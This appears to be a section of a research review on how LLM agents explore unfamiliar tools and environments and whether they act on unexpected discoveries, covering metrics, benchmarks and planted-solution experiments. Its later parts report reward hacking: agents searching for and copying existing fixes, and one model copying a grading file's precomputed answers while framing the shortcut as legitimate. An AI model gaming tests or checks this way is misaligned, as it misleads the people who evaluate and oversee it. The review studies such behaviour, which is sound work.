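Average regret can hide poor exploration, because an agent that settles early on the right option by luck has very little regret. Chen and colleagues compared two simple algorithms, UCB and a greedy algorithm that always takes the option with the best average so far. After 50 rounds, both had earned an average of 0.91 per round. But in 25% of runs the greedy algorithm never chose the best option between round 50 and round 300, compared with 3% for UCB. Chen and colleagues' trained models also had lower regret but more failures of this kind.

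Krishnamurthy and colleagues call such a run a *suffix failure*. Over $N$ runs, the frequency of suffix failures from round $t$ is

$$\text{SuffFailFreq}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{R=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{run } R \text{ never picks the best option in rounds } t,\dots,T\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If 8 of 20 runs never return to the best option in the second half, the frequency is 40%. The measure can detect a problem before the rewards do. In ten games of 100 rounds, GPT-4 with a basic prompt had a higher median reward than UCB, although in five of the games it never picked the best option in the second half. In a longer test of 500 rounds, its reward fell well behind.

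An agent can avoid suffix failures without learning anything. With five options, one that chooses at random has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of missing the best option for 50 rounds in a row. *MinFrac* helps to detect this. Let $f_a(t,R)$ be the fraction of the first $t$ rounds of run $R$ in which the agent chose option $a$. Then

$$\text{MinFrac}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{R=1}^{N}\min_a f_a(t,R).$$

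In a single run, MinFrac is the fraction of choices that go to the least-used option. If there are five options and the least-used one gets 4 of 100 choices, MinFrac is 0.04. Krishnamurthy and colleagues multiply MinFrac by the number of options, $K$, so that perfectly even choices score 1 and this example scores 0.20. A good agent's score falls as it concentrates on the better options. After 100 rounds, UCB scored 0.18, while GPT-4 scored 0.41 in one setup where it gave probabilities for the options instead of picking one, so it was still spreading its choices too evenly there.

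MinFrac depends only on the least-used option, so an agent that never tries one of the five options scores 0 however well it investigates the others. Researchers can calculate regret or suffix failures only if they know which option is best. They know this in a bandit they design themselves, but a real software project rarely has one best action that they can specify in advance.

### Measures for agents in environments

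In environments with more to find than payoffs, researchers can count what an agent discovers. Ye and colleagues' *Exploration Checkpoint Coverage* (ECC) is the share of a list of $M$ facts, or checkpoints $c_i$, that the agent discovers during a run $\tau$:

$$\text{ECC}(\tau)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[c_i\in\tau\right].$$

A program compiles a list of checkpoints from the game's internal data, including places, objects and actions that work on them. An agent that discovers 8 of 20 checkpoints scores 40%. The program marks a place as discovered when the agent receives its description, an object when it appears after the agent interacts with or examines something, and an action when the agent carries it out successfully, so no model has to judge the result.

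Coverage counts actions only when they succeed, so it gives little direct credit for informative failures. One of Ye and colleagues' agents tried to pick up a laptop while holding a book, and found out that it could carry only one object. The failed attempt would not count as a completed action, though it might help the agent find more checkpoints later.

Coverage also counts all facts equally. An agent that wanders into every room by chance can score as well as one that works through a plan, and an agent that investigates only what its task requires may score badly. Ye and colleagues addressed part of this problem by giving each explorer's notes to the same model, Qwen3-4B, and measuring whether they helped it complete tasks. Llama 3.1 8B covered 31% on average, while a version of Qwen3-4B trained on tasks covered 19%. Yet Llama's notes lowered the success rate by 1.7 percentage points,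 compared with 0.8 for the other model's notes. The difference is small, but there is no sign that the extra coverage was useful.

Engländer and colleagues' two measures separate finding something from using it. An agent makes $n$ attempts at each task, and $c$ of them include the event of interest. For *discovery@k*, the event is that the solution appears in the agent's input. For *interaction@k*, it is that one of the agent's commands refers to the solution. Both use the formula

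$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ all lack the event. With 3 interactions in 10 attempts, interaction@1 is $1-\tfrac{7}{10}=0.30$, and interaction@5 is

$$1-\frac{\binom{7}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}}=1-\frac{21}{252}\approx0.92 .$$

A simpler calculation, $1-0.7^5$, gives 0.83. The formula gives a higher value because it draws from the ten recorded attempts without replacement. Unlike the simpler calculation, it also gives the right answer on average over many repetitions of the experiment.

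An agent can have a high value at large $k$ even if its tendency to interact is weak. The agent in the example ignores the solution in seven attempts out of ten, yet at $k=5$ it looks almost certain to use it. Comparing values of $k$ helps to tell an agent whose behavior depends on the task from one that is inconsistent within each task. Suppose an agent interacts in all ten attempts at one task and in none at another. Both interaction@1 and interaction@5 are then 0.50. If it instead interacts in five of the ten attempts at each task, interaction@1 is still 0.50 but interaction@5 is nearly 1.

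Discovery means only that the solution's text reached the model's input. A low interaction rate may mean that the agent rarely found the solution, so Engländer and colleagues also report the rate among attempts that found it. If 8 of 10 attempts find it and 3 of those use it, that rate is 37.5%. They detect interaction by searching the agent's commands for the solution's name, which is easy to automate but imperfect. A command to delete the file would count as interaction, while one that printed every file in the folder might reveal the solution without counting. Using an obvious answer that somebody left in plain view is also quite different from designing a test.

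Task success is the most common measure of an agent, but it can hide a lack of exploration. An agent may succeed because it already knows the environment or because its usual routine happens to fit. Even when it has to explore, it may need to learn very little. Toh and colleagues calculate that an agent can get an informative response from all 28 scrambled tools in 47 calls. In their tests with changing labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 solved the first task, which needs four tools, in all 20 runs, but by then they had successfully called only about 21 and 22 of the tools on average. This incomplete exploration became a problem when the environment began to reassign the labels, because the agents were still discovering tools while their earlier findings went out of date.

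## Do agents provoke errors and run tests to learn how unfamiliar tools work?

Several recent agents can learn to use tools they have no information about by calling them, reading the results and adjusting. There is much less evidence that they cause errors on purpose, because most of the experiments give an agent no way to begin except by trial and error.

### Starting with no documentation

Toh and colleagues hid the names of the 28 tools in their simulated computer. They also gave arguments labels like arg_0 and used random names for the fields in each tool's output and for the words for success and failure. Only the commands for submitting an answer, skipping the task and ending the session keep their ordinary names.

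Each of the five tasks in a session needs four tools. One type of task is to find an encrypted file, decode it and decrypt it, which takes tools for listing folders, reading files, decoding text and decryption. The goal is in plain English, so the agent can work out what kinds of tools to look for. The agent has 100 actions per task.

Toh and colleagues ran 15 models through 20 sessions each. With ordinary names, the models completed all five tasks in 93% of sessions on average. With scrambled names the average was 32%, and the models differed enormously:

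| Model | Sessions completed, ordinary names | Sessions completed, scrambled names | Tasks solved out of 5, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 5.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 5.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 5.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 4.50 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95% | 55% | 4.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 45% | 3.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 10% | 2.05 |
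| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 5% | 2.05 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 90% | 5% | 1.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 0% | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85% | 0% | 0.05 |

Four more models completed no sessions with scrambled names: Gemma 4 26B, GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

Most of the weaker models failed by giving up. GPT-5.4 ended the session itself every time it failed in a scrambled environment, as did the GPT-OSS and Gemma models in nearly all their failures. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never quit. When they failed in the harder versions of the environment, they had run out of actions.

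A model can therefore score low in the table because it quit early, even if it could have worked out the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 20 sessions when Toh and colleagues set its reasoning effort to high, but at low effort it completed only 11 and quit the other nine. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model was able to finish the sessions it quit.

The successful agents still did not make the 47 calls needed to survey every tool. In the sessions where labels later changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro spent about 40 actions on the first task and Sonnet 5 about 46, and they successfully called only about 21 and 22 tools. Toh and colleagues describe this as unfinished discovery. It is also roughly what to expect from agents that were looking only for the tools they needed. Suppose an agent tries tools in random order until it has found the four that the task requires. On average it will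 try

$$4\times\frac{28+1}{4+1}=23.2$$

of them. The two models stopped slightly sooner than that, so these totals contain no sign of exploration for the sake of later tasks. Stopping there was reasonable for an agent that didn't expect the labels to change.

Deliberate errors are also hard to identify in these results, because with no arguments listed, first calls will often fail whatever the agent expects. In the run that Toh and colleagues use as an illustration, the agent wrongly guessed that fn_d588 read files, called it and got an error. That call doesn't meet the condition that a deliberate probe offers no direct gain. The paper doesn't report how often first calls were empty, or whether the basic prompt asked for experiments.

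A failed call also used only one of 100 actions, so an agent's willingness to make such calls is weak evidence that it was seeking information. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, describes a case in which agents risked more. Some OpenAI agents joined experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, in order to gather information for a larger group about a scorer they could not see.

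### Working out what has changed

Once an agent knows some tools, it can run better experiments, because an unexpected result tells it something about its earlier beliefs. Toh and colleagues tested this by reassigning seven of the 28 labels after each task. The change always had the same structure: each of the seven tools took over the label of the next, and the last took over the label of the first. There is an efficient way to find a tool that has moved, which Toh and colleagues call *cycle tracing*. Here is a small example with three moved tools and one that stayed put:

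| Label | Tool before the change | Tool after the change |
|---|---|---|
| fn_a | read a file | decode text |
| fn_b | ping a host | read a file |
| fn_c | decode text | ping a host |
| fn_d | list a folder | list a folder |

Suppose the agent remembers the middle column and wants to read a file.

1. It calls fn_a and gets the output of the decoding tool. It can recognise the tool because the field names in the output move with it.
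2. Its notes show that the decoding tool used to be at fn_c, so it calls fn_c and gets the output of the ping tool.
3. The ping tool used to be at fn_b, so it calls fn_b, which reads the file.

The agent can do this without knowing about cycles. When it finds the decoding tool at fn_a, it can infer that the tool's old label, fn_c, now runs something else. Most other labels still run the same tools as before, and an unchanged label can't run the missing tool. The best place to look is therefore fn_c, which has certainly changed.

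With seven moved tools, tracing takes at most six extra calls, while trying the other labels at random takes 14 on average. A task needs four tools, so the expected cost of tracing per task is

$$\left(1-\frac{\binom{21}{4}}{\binom{28}{4}}\right)\times6\approx4.25$$

extra actions. The bracket is the probability, about 71%, that at least one of the four tools has moved. One trip around the cycle finds all the moved tools, so the cost is the same if the agent has lost several.

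Toh and colleagues compared this figure with the number of actions Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 took on the second to fifth tasks. Beyond the five actions that a task requires, Gemini took about 24 and Sonnet about 32, which is 5.6 and 7.5 times as many as tracing requires.

Those ratios somewhat overstate the agents' inefficiency, because both models also used more than five actions when the labels never changed. Subtracting the actions they used in that version leaves about 19 extra actions for Gemini and 21 for Sonnet, between four and five times as many as tracing requires. The reference figure is also optimistic, because it holds only if the agent already knows every tool and one call always identifies the tool now at a label. If an agent passes an argument to a label that now runs one of the nine tools that take no arguments, the error presumably narrows the possibilities to those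 nine, and the agent must call again.

Toh and colleagues used a more direct test that avoids these problems. They checked whether the agent called the next label in the chain within three actions of a call that revealed a changed label. Gemini did so in 11.0% of 484 cases, compared with the 10.8% expected from choosing at random among the labels it knew. Sonnet did so in 14.1% of 604 cases, compared with 10.6% for random choice. The difference for Sonnet is probably real but far too small to suggest that the model had found the strategy.

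The labels changed four times in a session, always in the same way, so an agent could have learned from one change how to handle the next. Gemini's average number of actions fell from 30 on the second task to 24 on the fifth, while Sonnet's rose from 33 to 43. Each change also made more of an agent's notes outdated, which may explain some of Sonnet's rise, but these results give little evidence that either model was learning a better way to recover.

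More reasoning helped the agents finish but did not make them trace the chain. With changing labels, Gemini completed 10% of sessions at low effort and 90% at high effort, mainly because it kept searching instead of quitting. Sonnet never quit, but higher effort reduced its calls to labels it had already explored from 164 to 132 per session, while its rate of following the chain stayed at 14%.

The claim in the paper's abstract that extra reasoning "only amplifies" brute-force search fairly describes Gemini's persistence, but Sonnet's search became less wasteful. Extra reasoning also did not reliably increase the number of tokens used per solved task. When labels changed, Gemini used about 3,300 at every level of effort, and Sonnet used the most at the lowest level, where it often ran out of actions.

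Better memory had a similar effect. When Toh and colleagues gave Gemini a lasting table of tools and procedures that it could update, it made fewer repeated calls, but it followed the chain in only 12.8% of cases, still close to chance. The table contained what Gemini needed for tracing if it looked up where the newly found tool used to be, but Gemini rarely acted on that information.

The problem is even harder for agents when a surprise could have several causes. Toh and colleagues combined changing labels with random timeouts and the ten-action countdown. The models completed an average of 23% of sessions with changing labels alone, but only 3% with all three disturbances. Sonnet 5 completed every session with changing labels alone and none with all three.

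An agent has reason to repeat a call that timed out, but to try a different label when the current one no longer runs the expected tool. When timeouts were the only disturbance, Sonnet immediately repeated a timed-out call 72% of the time, whereas GPT-OSS 20B never did. But Sonnet's calls to outdated labels rose from 2.3 per task when only the labels changed to 5.3 with all three disturbances, perhaps because it treated evidence of a changed label as another temporary fault.

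### Agents that fail to learn from an empty call

Empty calls work well in the scrambled environment, but in another test agents made them repeatedly and learned nothing. Hallinan and colleagues took 150 simple problems from an existing test of tool use, such as finding the current weather or the area of a polygon. Each problem came with two to four tools, which they renamed function_1, function_2 and so on. In one version, the agent saw a description of what each tool did but not its arguments.

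GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini initially scored zero in this version because they kept calling the tools without arguments. They did so even though the prompt that Hallinan and colleagues print for these problems tells the agent to try an unclear tool "with plausible parameters to learn how it behaves". The prompt also says that experimenting is better than failing to respond.

The tool list most likely misled the models. A tool with a description but no listed arguments appears to take none, so calling it without arguments would seem correct. If so, these empty calls were mistakes, although in a log they would look exactly like the most useful probe in the scrambled environment. Models did much better when they saw argument names without descriptions, apparently because meaningful names were enough for them to guess the rest.

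The failed calls did contain useful information. When Hallinan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the tools' documentation from the logs, without showing it the right answer, performance reached 0.86 after an average of fewer than three rounds, compared with 0.95 for agents with perfect documentation. GPT-5 could therefore work out the arguments when the scaffold had it explain the log, but it hadn't done so on its own while solving the problem.

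This method worked much less well for tools that never return an error. In a chess test, the agent chose among four engines that recommend moves. Each engine plays strongly in one phase of the game and makes random moves in the others. Without documentation, GPT-5 chose the right engine 23.5% of the time, about the same as random choice. Documentation written from the logs of 200 practice positions raised this to 40.1%, and accurate documentation raised it to 64.4%.

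Hallinan and colleagues say that their method learns when to use each engine, but some of the descriptions it produced are wrong. One recommended the opening specialist for "simplified positions, especially endgames", where that engine moves at random. In a similar test with engines of three different strengths, the description of the weakest praised its tactics and didn't mention that it was the weakest. An agent can learn a fact about a tool directly from an error message, but it can detect a chess engine's weakness only by comparing many noisy results. To do this efficiently, it would have to give several engines the same position and compare their moves. The chess prompt allowed one call per move and told the agent to choose the strongest engine each time, so the agent couldn't run that experiment.

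### Training agents to try tools first

Trainers can also teach a model to test its tools before relying on them. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three open Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They first had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, solve problems under a prompt that required an exploration phase. They then used another prompt to filter the runs, keeping only those that included a plan, some exploration of the tools and a check of the results. They trained the smaller models to imitate these runs, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for following the required format and for giving a correct final answer.

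The test-time prompt contains instructions to make a plan and carry it out, but doesn't mention exploration. Any testing of tools is therefore unprompted in the sense that the model wasn't instructed to do it, but the training data contained many examples of it.

On StableToolBench, a collection of problems that need one to three tools, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 43.4% of problems before the training and 66.4% after it. Most of that gain doesn't depend on trying tools out. When Gao and colleagues trained the same model on runs that went straight to the solution, it solved 61.5%, about five points less than with runs that included trials and self-correction. In a separate comparison without reinforcement learning, removing the trial phase from the training data lowered the score from 59.7% to 55.4%.

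The benefit seems to extend to new tools. Gao and colleagues tested the model on ToolHop, where the output of one tool often becomes the input of the next, and sorted the tools by how closely their documentation resembled anything in the training data. Their method helped more than training without trials on problems that involved an unfamiliar tool. The model trained without trials also tended to call familiar tools most, while the model trained with trials used familiar and unfamiliar tools about equally.

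It is less clear that the model learned to seek information. In one published example, the question was how many more letters "Lori" has than the first name of Frances Freeling Broderip's sibling. The trained model announced an exploration phase and called a tool named extract_first_name on "Lori Lyons". This call was directly useful as a natural first step towards the answer. The model then tried the tool on Broderip's own name, which the question didn't require. That was closer to a real test, but the tool's name and first result had already shown what it did.

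The filter encouraged this by accepting a call on the user's real data as exploration, as long as the model's written reasoning presented the call as a way to understand the tool. Some of the training examples may therefore have taught the model to describe ordinary steps as tests. Every example had to contain exploration, so none showed the model skipping it when a tool was already clear. Testing a well-documented tool with an obvious name is consistent with a fixed habit, although it can still be sensible if documentation is often wrong.

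Gao and colleagues also show how a model rewarded in training for accurate tool calls handled the same question. It invented an argument called output_format, got an error and removed it. Three calls later, it gave the same argument to a similar tool and got the same error, so it hadn't applied the lesson from the first tool to the second. The model trained with trials avoided this problem, and across ToolHop its errors fell most in the category of calls that failed or returned nothing useful.

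Gao and colleagues warn that a model inclined to try out unknown tools may change or damage data, and they recommend guardrails or an isolated environment.

### Games without instructions

The newest models have done very well in environments that come with no documentation. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions at each step. It isn't told the rules, the goal, or which cells form an object.

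The score depends on how many actions the agent needs on each level, compared with people seeing the game for the first time. An agent gets 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The score is more informative about exploration than a success rate, because an agent that presses buttons at random may eventually finish a level but loses points for every wasted action.

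At launch, the best verified score on an unpublished set of ARC Prize games was 0.51%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% by December.

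Much of the difference between Astra's two scores comes from memory. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the other preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the other, it scored 98.4% and 98.6%, so extra effort made little difference.

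OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. The low scores of early summer were therefore partly due to forgetting. An agent that forgets why it tried something, or what it concluded, has to repeat the experiment.

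Other scaffolds supply a method of experimenting as well as memory. Zeng and colleagues' scaffold has a model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. It reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Fable 5 replaying the games where Opus scored below 80. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by putting it inside a larger agent system.

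*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test ideas about a game with short batches of actions and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. The system had to run offline on a single graphics card, with a compressed open model, and still scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder states that the system has no learned exploration policy.

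These systems show that current models can carry out a programme of experiments when a scaffold organises it. They are weaker evidence that models experiment unprompted, since people designed the procedure. According to ARC Prize's post, its own scaffolds help the model remember but do not prescribe how to test hypotheses. Astra's result is therefore the best evidence from these games that a model can work out for itself what to try. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI rewarded or demonstrated similar behaviour in training.

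The action counts make blind trial and error an unlikely explanation for Astra's scores, but they include both actions that teach the agent something and actions that carry out its plan. An agent could explore clumsily and make up for it with excellent planning. Separating the two would require a record of what the agent believed before each move, or a test in which it had to explore before it could score.

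ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. Cycle tracing requires a similar ability, because the agent has to represent which tool moved where and reason backwards from it. Toh and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 did not discover cycle tracing, but they published a month before ARC Prize reported on Astra, so their result may not hold for the newest models.

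## Do agents act on unexpected things they discover?

An experiment is useful only if the agent changes course when the result is unexpected. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly failed to do this when tools changed labels in the scrambled environment. However, tracing a missing tool took several steps of inference, so they may have noticed the surprise but been unable to reason from it. A simpler test would show the agent something surprising, plainly useful and easy to use.

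In an April 2026 study, Engländer and colleagues planted solutions to measure agents' "environmental curiosity", their term for the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations.

### Complete solutions in plain view

Besides Terminal-Bench, the study used two other benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. SWE-Bench Verified asks agents to fix real problems in software projects, and AppWorld simulates everyday apps for things like email and payments. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, the planted solution was a file called solution.sh. In AppWorld, the researchers added a command to the help page and documented that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

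The table shows how often the solution appeared in the agent's input, and how often the agent then opened it, ran it or otherwise referred to it in a command. The version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning tested here had extra training on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Terminal-Bench: saw / used | SWE-Bench: saw / used | AppWorld: saw / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% / 37% | 98% / 17% | 98% / 0.5% |
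| GLM-4.7 | 79% / 50% | 53% / 6% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned | 80% / 50% | 94% / 15% | 91% / 6.3% |

Terminal-Bench has the highest rates, but its prompt told agents to investigate every file they discovered. Even so, gpt-oss-120b ignored the solution file in about 54% of the attempts in which it saw the file, and the other two models did so in about 37%. The AppWorld prompt told agents to begin by listing the available commands, which explains why they nearly always saw the planted command.

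In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b had to message some of the user's roommates and friends. In its reasoning, it listed the "solution" command among the apps it had found, then moved on to the phone app. It seems to have mistaken the command for another app.

Even the agents that opened the file did not always benefit from it. The planted file raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 44.5% to 55.9%, a gain of about 11 points. If every attempt that used the file had succeeded, and those attempts had otherwise been typical, the gain would have been

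$$0.371\times(1-0.445)\approx0.21,$$

or 21 points. Some agents probably looked at the solution and didn't follow it, or opened it on tasks they would have solved anyway.

### What raised and lowered the rate

More reasoning increased use of the solution on two of the benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench attempts where gpt-oss-120b saw the solution, the model used it 18% of the time at low reasoning effort, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On SWE-Bench, the share of all attempts that used the solution rose from 0.8% to 17%, partly because the agent came across the file more often. On AppWorld, use of the solution stayed close to zero at every level.

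Specific instructions worked better than general ones. Adding "Be curious" to a prompt that already asked for exploration raised use of the file by about one point, while the instruction to investigate every file raised it far more.

On SWE-Bench, giving gpt-oss-120b a dedicated tool for editing files lowered the rate at which it used the solution, from 17% to 11% in the Terminus scaffold and from 16% to 8% in SWE-agent. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editing tool starts editing without looking around. Agents that did use the solution did so at about the same point with or without the tool, so the tool seems to have prevented investigation, not just delayed it.

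The editing tool also made agents better at the ordinary tasks. In SWE-agent, gpt-oss-120b solved 6% of the unmodified SWE-Bench tasks without it and 51% with it. An agent with a good routine can therefore succeed more often while following up fewer surprises, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the most curious configurations also perform best. That claim holds for the prompts but not for the tools.

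The effect of narrow training is less clear. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with the solution command available:

| Result on AppWorld | Trained on AppWorld | Trained on broader tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task in a single attempt | 44% | 35% |
| Solved it at least once in ten attempts | about 66% | 69% |
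| Used the solution in a single attempt | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Used it at least once in ten attempts | 27% | 42% |

The narrowly trained model was more reliable on a single attempt, but it gained less from repeated attempts and used the solution less often. The difference in how often the models used the solution on a single attempt was small, but it appeared in all three pairs of training runs. The difference in tasks solved over ten attempts is less certain, because the results of individual training runs overlapped.

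On Terminal-Bench, the narrowly trained model also used the solution less often, in 41% of attempts compared with 50% for the other model. But it saw the solution file less often too. Dividing the rate of use by the rate of seeing the file gives about 63% for both models, so narrow training made the agent less likely to find the solution on this benchmark but no less likely to use it once found.

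A third copy, trained only on software engineering tasks, used the solution on SWE-Bench more often than the broadly trained copy (21% versus 15%, from one training run each), so narrow training doesn't always reduce follow-up. Engländer and colleagues don't report a rate for the model before this training, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning itself reduces follow-up.

The choice of training data may have mattered, because for each task they kept only the shortest successful run out of five, which would tend to remove runs where the agent stopped to investigate something. They also tried three remedies: selecting runs with curious first steps, removing and restoring files partway through a run, and inserting disruptive steps that the agent had to recover from. None of these made agents use the solutions more.

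### Restraint or inattention?

A model might also avoid a labelled solution because using it looks like cheating. Many developers want that restraint, and it would be weak evidence about how curious the model is.

This explanation is consistent with the prompts, none of which specified whether agents could use a solution they found. The prompts for Terminal-Bench and AppWorld mentioned grading and included the sentence "You must complete the task all by yourself". In context, that sentence forbids asking the user for help, but a cautious model could read it as also forbidding ready-made answers.

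The agents' written reasoning gives little evidence that they deliberately held back from using the solutions they saw. GLM-4.7 sorted the attempts in which agents saw the solution but didn't use it, and none of its categories covered thinking that using it would be cheating. The closest was an explicit preference for solving the task independently, which accounted for 4.9% of gpt-oss-120b's cases on Terminal-Bench and less elsewhere. In half of its Terminal-Bench cases, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in its reasoning, and in another 45% it mentioned the solution but didn't plan to investigate. In some of that 45%, it may have held back without saying so. On SWE-Bench, though, both gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 didn't mention the solution in more than 96% of cases.

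The file names are better evidence of inattention. An agent that avoided solution.sh out of scruple should have been more willing to open README.md, but on Terminal-Bench, renaming the file raised gpt-oss-120b's rate only from 37.1% to 37.5%. The alternative names on SWE-Bench can't distinguish scruple from inattention because they all contained the word "solution". The effect of the editing tool also suggests inattention, since there is no obvious reason why a more convenient way to edit files would give a model more scruples.

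Inattention therefore probably explains most of the unused solutions on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench. The evidence for this is weaker on AppWorld, because the command's description openly offered the answer and the researchers didn't test a neutrally worded one.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* but treated using the answer as misconduct. They hid answers in a file system alongside 13 single-player games, such as Wordle, and counted how often agents read them over three consecutive games. The rate was 11% for gpt-oss-120b, 0% for GPT-5.4, 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 56% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A low rate could mean that a model declined to read the answer or that it never looked in the right folder.

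In further tests on five models, Roth and colleagues found that agents generally took shortcuts more often as the games got harder, and less often when the prompt forbade it. They concede that an agent may open a file out of curiosity rather than to cheat. The same action therefore counts as curiosity in one study and as cheating in the other, and readers can't tell from either count why the agent did it.

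### Newer models that go looking for answers

The models in the solution-injection study date from 2025, and several newer models often look for existing answers. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 300 software problems that people had already fixed. With the standard prompt and internet access, the models tried to find or reconstruct an existing fix in 61–90% of runs. Adding an instruction to work out the solution independently reduced this to 10–14%.

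These models could evidently hold back when told to, but rarely did by default. A panel of the same three models classified the runs, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers on 88% of the attempts the reviewers checked.

The change is also visible within one family of models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* compares scores on such problems before and after Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, removed the project history and restricted internet access. On SWE-bench Multilingual, at the highest reasoning setting, the restrictions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than 1 point, Opus 4.7's by about 4 and Opus 4.8's by about 9. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, an automated audit found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. OpenAI's GPT models showed no comparable rise.

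However, an agent that suspects a fix exists, looks for it and copies it is using information it expected to find. Engländer and colleagues say that current agents can already do this but fail to revise a plan in response to something they weren't looking for.

In one of Jain's cases, an agent did change its plan after an unexpected result. It tried to reproduce a bug using the copy of the program installed on its machine, but the bug did not appear because that copy already included the fix. The agent correctly inferred that someone had solved the problem and began to search for the solution, although the benchmark's designers would have preferred it to carry on as before.

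Training may have taught models to use answers in this way. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes an example from the AI company Poolside. During reinforcement learning, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend because of project history that the developers had failed to remove. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning took some kind of shortcut in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the other, though the rest of their later training also differed.

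Thaman tested 13 models. In 72% of the runs where a model took a shortcut, it gave an explicit rationale, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. OpenAI's o3, for example, had to extract certain records from a large log. It listed the contents of its folder, noticed a file of precomputed answers meant for the grading program and copied the answers. This is similar to the behaviour that was rare in AppWorld.

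A model's restraint also varies with the setting. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models hard programming tasks in an environment with the answers removed. Nearly all of them searched for an answer anyway, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not, although it often retrieved fixes in Cursor's audit. Gui's agents could read files but not change them, and their instructions differed from those in Cursor's audit. Either difference may have discouraged the search.

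### Surprises that are fair to use

Agents often ignore their own measurements, which restraint can't explain. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b on simulated research tasks, such as identifying the ions in a chemical sample. In 68% of runs, the agent gathered a result and then didn't take it into account. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26% of runs.

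These figures probably make the agents look somewhat worse than they were. A run counted toward the 68% if the agent overlooked even one result, and an agent that never met contrary evidence had nothing to revise. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine procedures (82% of runs), where many results may need no response. But they also ignored it in 60% of runs on problems that required them to form and test hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the runs from written traces, so it could have missed conclusions that a model reached but didn't write down.

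*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a similar pattern. An agent with a planning prompt moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to more hypotheses or tests, without ever stating a belief and updating it.

Amayuelas and colleagues cite the solution-injection study as evidence that tool-using agents do not measurably improve their predictions from what they observe. The study doesn't quite support that, because it measured whether agents used a solution. An agent could, without opening the solution file, learn that it exists and correctly predict what it would do.

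An experimenter could test whether agents leave unexpected discoveries unused out of restraint or inattention by varying what they find and whether they have explicit permission to use it. Some agents would find a complete solution. Others would find something equally helpful that clearly wouldn't be cheating to use, such as a note saying that a library function is broken and giving a working replacement. Half of each group would also read in their prompt that they may use anything in the directory. The prompt shouldn't mention solutions, because that would draw attention to the file.

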